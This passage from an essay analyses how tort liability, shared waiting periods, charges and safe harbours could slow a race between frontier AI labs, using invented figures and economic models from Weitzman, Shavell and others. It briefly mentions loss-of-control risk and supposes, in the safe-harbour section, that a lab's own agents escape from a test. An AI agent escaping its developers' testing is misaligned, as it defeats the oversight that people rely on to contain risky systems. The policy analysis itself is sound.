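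In a large cyberattack, many victims won't discover that AI was involved, and others will have only economic losses that the law doesn't compensate. Security rules and incident reports would have to address the harm that lawsuits miss. An agency that receives incident reports from every lab may also spot a pattern that no single lab can see.

Loss of control is the most difficult case because it is where rules are most needed and officials know least, so a detailed technical rule could easily be wrong. A waiting period requires less knowledge, since officials only have to judge that more time would help and then check that the period has passed.

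The cost of running the system matters least. If inspectors at five labs cost $50m a year (an invented figure), they would cost a tenth of the $500m of expected harm that a one-month delay prevents in the running example.

However, Shavell's four tests leave out competition. A rule that binds every lab has the advantage of removing the fear of losing customers by waiting.

### A price or a quantity

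A government that wants less pollution can charge companies for each tonne or limit the number of tonnes. Economists call the first method control by price and the second control by quantity. Kolstad and colleagues liken liability to a price, because a company weighs the damages it expects to pay against the cost of being careful. A shared calendar controls by quantity, because it fixes how long labs wait.

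*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows that a government that knows all the costs and benefits can get the same result by setting either a price or a quantity. It can set the best quantity directly, or set the price that leads companies to choose that quantity. If the government is unsure about costs, it doesn't know how much companies will do under a fixed price, or how much they will have to spend under a fixed quantity.

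Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, because some airlines could do it more cheaply than others. But offering a price per flight is worse, because airlines might supply too few and people would die.

Suppose (with invented figures) that a government thinks labs should wait four months before their next training run. At that point, it expects another month to cost a lab $300m and prevent $300m of expected harm. Each month of waiting costs the lab $50m more than the one before, and the lab's costs may be $100m a month higher or lower than the government expects. The government can require four months, or charge the lab $300m for every month it doesn't wait. Under the charge, a lab with high costs waits two months and a lab with low costs waits six.

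| How fast the benefit of another month falls | Best wait | Wait under the charge | Loss from the charge | Loss from requiring four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By $200m a month | 3.6 or 4.4 months | 2 or 6 months | $320m | $20m |
| By $25m a month | 2.7 or 5.3 months | 2 or 6 months | $17m | $67m |

In the top row, each month short of the right wait does much more damage than the last, so the fixed wait is far better. In the bottom row, a month more or less makes little difference to safety, and it is better to let the lab respond to its own costs. If *b* is how fast the benefit of another month falls, *c* is how fast its cost rises and *σ*² is the variance of the lab's costs, the charge beats the fixed wait by:

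*σ*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²)

The charge is therefore better if *c* is larger than *b*, and the fixed wait is better if *b* is larger.

People who fear a catastrophe are right to place themselves in the top row, as they often do, if disaster strikes beyond some level of capability and everyone knows roughly where that level is. But suppose the danger ends after a wait that could equally well be anything from zero to 36 months. Each month of waiting then removes the same 1/36 of the risk, so the benefit of another month stays constant over that range, and the rule favours a price. Steep damage is a good argument for a calendar only if labs or officials can estimate when it becomes steep.

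Liability also differs from a flat charge because, if a lab always pays for the harm it causes, its expected bill rises as steeply as the harm. If the lab also judges the risk correctly, it will choose the best wait in both rows, which neither the charge nor the calendar achieves. This advantage disappears once the harm exceeds what the lab can pay, because the bill stops rising while the harm keeps growing. For the largest disasters, the judgment-proof problem is therefore a stronger reason for a calendar than the steepness of the damage.

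Another practical reason for a calendar is that it is easy to check whether a lab has waited 90 days. Weitzman notes a similar advantage in regulating open-pit mines. Nobody can easily measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from a mine, but anyone can check whether it has installed the required equipment.

According to Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, governments that respond to each other's policies can each still use the same comparison of slopes to choose between a charge and a limit. The result assumes that their uncertainties are independent. But each government considers only its own costs and benefits, so a country where domestic harm rises gently may choose a charge when a limit would be better for the world.

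### Why the two can work better together

Officials may have to set one standard for all labs because they can't tell how dangerous each one is. Liability is greater for more dangerous labs, but labs don't always pay for the harm they cause. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that combining a shared standard with liability can reduce both problems.

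In an invented example, Lab A could cause $100m of harm and Lab B could cause $2.5bn. At either lab, spending $10m on care leaves a 10% chance of an accident, and doubling the spending halves that chance. A lab that has an accident has a 36% chance of having to pay.

| Policy | Lab A spends | Lab B spends | Total care and expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | $10m | $50m | $120m |
| Liability alone | $6m | $30m | $136m |
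| One standard for both, without liability | $36m | $36m | $144m |
| A $10m standard plus liability | $10m | $30m | $133m |

The standard falls from $36m to $10m once liability is available, because liability already makes the more dangerous lab spend $30m and the standard only has to deal with Lab A. But if the chance of having to pay were below about 26%, the $36m standard would do better than any combination. If both labs always paid in full, liability would produce the ideal result without a standard.

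By the same logic, a common waiting period could be shorter if liability made the most dangerous labs wait longer. But Shavell's model doesn't include a race, so the more dangerous lab may not wait longer if its rivals wait only the minimum time.

Officials may also know things that labs don't, such as which foreign groups are trying to steal the labs' models. Shavell extends his model to a case where the regulator knows part of the risk that companies can only guess at. A standard can then correct for companies that underestimate the danger, which liability can't do because it relies on what they believe.

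Kolstad and colleagues find another reason to use both. Even when every victim sues and every company can pay, a company that is unsure how much care a court will demand may take too much or too little.

Suppose the right amount of care for a lab costs $100m and leaves $20m of expected harm. At that point, spending another $1m would prevent another $1m of harm. Suppose also that the court is equally likely to set its standard anywhere in a certain range. Extra care then reduces both the lab's chance of losing in court and the harm it would have to pay for if it lost.

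| Range of possible court standards | Saving from less harm | Saving from a lower chance of losing | Total saved by another $1m of care | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $90m to $110m | $0.5m | $1m | $1.5m | Too much care |
| $50m to $150m | $0.5m | $0.2m | $0.7m | Too little care |
| $80m to $150m | $0.7m | $0.3m | $1m | The right amount |

A new technology is likely to be in the middle row, where the court's standard is very uncertain. Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as their example in 1987, and frontier AI is probably similar. The last row shows what happens if the government sets a minimum of $80m and courts never accept less. The minimum is lower than the right amount of care, but it makes courts predictable enough for the lab to spend the full $100m. Kolstad and colleagues conclude more generally that a safety standard should be lower when combined with liability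 than when used alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, added a mild assumption that the proof needed.

A tax can also fill the gap. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) proposes using liability as fully as possible and adding a tax only to make up for victims who don't sue. If a lab had a 30% chance of paying damages, the tax would equal the other 70% of the expected harm. The government would have to estimate that harm in advance, though, which liability doesn't require.

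### The month's delay under each combination

In the running example, waiting a month prevents $500m of expected harm. It costs the lab $200m if its rivals also wait and $800m if they don't. The table assumes that a lab under full liability always pays and has enough money to do so. Each cell compares the damages the lab avoids by waiting with the cost of waiting.

| | Each lab decides alone | The labs can agree to wait together |
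| --- | --- | --- |
| No liability | $0 against $800m: release today | $0 against $200m: release today |
| Full liability | $500m against $800m: release today | $500m against $200m: wait |

The labs wait only if they have both a reason to slow down and a way to do it together. Without liability, they could agree to wait but have no reason to, because the harm falls on other people. Liability gives each lab a reason to wait, but a lab that waited alone would lose too much. The table leaves out the losses a disaster would cause the labs themselves, which are why Fudenberg and Koh's firms sometimes pace without any liability.

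The result depends on the expected harm that the delay prevents (*H*), the share of that harm that the lab expects to pay for (*s*), the cost of waiting when all labs wait (*c*), and the business a lab loses by waiting alone (*L*).

- The delay is good for society if *H* > *c*.
- Liability alone makes the lab wait if *sH* > *c* + *L*.
- The labs will want to agree on waiting if *sH* > *c*.

Liability and an agreement are both necessary when *sH* is between *c* and *c* + *L*, or $200m and $800m in the example. If the lab pays for all the harm, this range corresponds to a disaster costing between $20bn and $80bn. If the disaster would cost $100bn, waiting the month would save the lab $1bn in expected damages, so it would wait whatever its rivals did.

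So a larger harm can make liability sufficient, but only for a lab that could pay at least $80bn. The lab with only $10bn and the richer lab with a 30% chance of having to pay wouldn't even want an agreement, because waiting together costs $200m and they save only $100m and $150m respectively by waiting.

A limit imposed by the government doesn't depend on *s*. If Congress requires the month and enforces it, every lab waits, even if no victim could sue. The penalty has to be large, because a lab that released early while its rivals waited would save $200m and might take $600m of their business. Without liability, a penalty that the lab was certain to pay would have to exceed $800m. Full liability reduces that threshold to $300m, because releasing early also adds $500m to the lab's expected damages.

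A voluntary agreement has the same weakness, because even under full liability each lab would gain $300m by cheating on an agreement that all of them want. The "wait" in the table therefore depends on the labs being able to detect and punish cheating.

The government can also be wrong about the harm. If the worst plausible disaster would cost $10bn, the month's delay would prevent only $100m of expected harm, and requiring it would waste $100m at each lab. Labs that paid for their harms would have no reason to agree to it. A mandatory limit can replace liability if officials judge the danger roughly correctly, while liability with a voluntary agreement requires the labs to judge it correctly and the courts to make them pay.

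### A shared limit in court

Courts seldom examine a lab's pace in negligence cases, partly because there is no accepted standard for how long a lab should wait. A shared calendar could provide one. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a breach of an industry safety standard as strong evidence of negligence, and a breach of a safety statute as even stronger and sometimes conclusive evidence.

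If a court treats the shared month as reasonable care, a lab with a 30% chance of paying risks $450m by releasing early, compared with an extra $150m under strict liability. The $450m figure applies only if victims don't have to prove that the month would have prevented the harm. The lab could still gain $800m by cheating, so the limit would need its own penalty.

However, complying with a standard doesn't normally prove that a company was careful. If a lab waits the full 30 days and its last test reveals a serious danger, a jury can still find that it should have waited longer. The 30-day wait is then a minimum, and liability gives labs a reason to do more.

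Teachout expects a pact to weaken liability instead. In The Capitol Forum, she mentions the political and informational power a cartel would have but doesn't explain how that power would weaken lawsuits. It could plausibly do so in at least two ways. If every lab follows the same timetable, a victim can't point to a more careful competitor that waited longer. Labs that already meet to discuss pace can also lobby together for immunity, which Teachout thinks could be worth trillions of dollars.

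Her worry is most convincing when labs write the standard themselves. Courts can find a whole industry careless, but they do so more readily when at least one company has shown that a precaution is practical. A legislature could avoid much of the problem by setting the limit in a statute that preserves the right to sue.

Teachout also describes how liability can lead to better rules. Product lawsuits forced companies to disclose dangers, she says, and the disclosures helped produce regulations on things like seat belts and warning labels. If labs obtained immunity as part of a pacing deal, lawmakers would lose this source of information when they needed it to decide whether the pace was safe.

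### Trading compliance for protection

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a set standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for AI labs. Labs could choose to have private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, check that they meet a heightened standard of care. A certified lab would gain protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. On those terms, a lab whose own agents escaped from a test would still face ordinary liability.

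A safe harbour can be a strong incentive to wait. Suppose a lab that waits the month becomes immune from all damages over the model. Under full liability, waiting saves it the $1.5bn it would expect to pay if it released today. That is more than the $800m it would lose by waiting alone, so it waits even if its rivals don't. If it had only a 30% chance of having to pay, immunity would be worth $450m, and it would wait only if its rivals did too. Labs therefore have little reason to join a voluntary scheme like Ball's unless they already fear lawsuits.

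The drawback of this incentive is that the lab then has no financial reason to reduce the remaining risk. After the month, outsiders still face $1bn of expected harm. If a second month would reduce the risk from 2% to 1.5%, it would cut expected harm by another $250m. Under full liability, labs that could agree to wait together would do so if waiting cost less than $250m. A lab with immunity wouldn't spend anything on the second month. Van der Merwe and colleagues make this point about safe harbours in general, warning that they could freeze safety practices while the science is still young.

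There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability where courts are unpredictable, because fear of mistaken verdicts can discourage useful products. A weaker form of this protection would presume that a certified lab took reasonable care, but let victims rebut this by showing that the lab knew of a particular danger. That would protect a lab against mistaken verdicts without rewarding it for ignoring its own test results.

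Ball wants several private organisations to compete to certify labs, with safeguards to stop them from attracting labs by being lenient. Competition might produce better tests, but it is a poor fit for a shared limit. If one certifier requires a 30-day wait and another requires 60, a lab in a hurry will choose the first. The wait would work as a shared limit only if every certifier enforced the same minimum.

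Ball also points out that developers update their models almost weekly, and that the line between a new model and an improved old one is becoming less clear. A lab could avoid a minimum gap between generations by calling its next model an update. He would regulate the company rather than the model, which would let inspectors look at all the company's training, including work on models it keeps for internal use.

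### Gap-filler or centrepiece

In 2024, Weil debated van der Merwe and colleagues about whether tort law or regulation should come first. Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a way to fill the gap until Congress regulates frontier AI, and as a useful supplement afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. They note that courts sometimes limit a company's liability because the harm is so large, and that tort law does little about harms such as election interference, which injure no particular person.

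They would keep liability even after regulation existed. A court can judge a new technology case by case while a regulator is still updating its rules. Many courts in many states are also harder for an industry to influence than one agency. And the threat of damages makes it more expensive to break rules that inspectors can't easily check, as is likely the case with many rules about AI training.

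Weil would make liability the main policy and use others to fill its gaps. He argues that regulators know less than labs about frontier models, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Labs would follow most of the clearly worthwhile rules anyway if they expected to pay for harm. Regulation is also poor at making companies look for new safety methods, whereas strict liability rewards that search because a lab that finds a better method pays less in damages. He therefore thinks regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability for the same reduction in risk.

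He is probably right about the search for new methods, at least for harms that labs could pay for. His comparison with regulation is less convincing when labs are racing, because a rule that binds every lab can then cause a delay that full liability doesn't.

But the regulation van der Merwe and colleagues have in mind, mainly safety standards and perhaps licences, wouldn't necessarily fix this either. They recognise that one careless lab can pressure the others to cut corners. A common safety standard limits how far they can cut them, but labs that meet it can still race to finish first. Slowing them down requires a rule about time or computing power, a different kind of regulation that their article doesn't discuss.

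Weil makes liability the centrepiece of his proposal, but his list of supplements leaves room for a shared limit. It includes antitrust exemptions and international coordination, which he says may be justified to calm a race. He also sees a case for directly regulating open models and for government help in protecting labs from foreign hackers.
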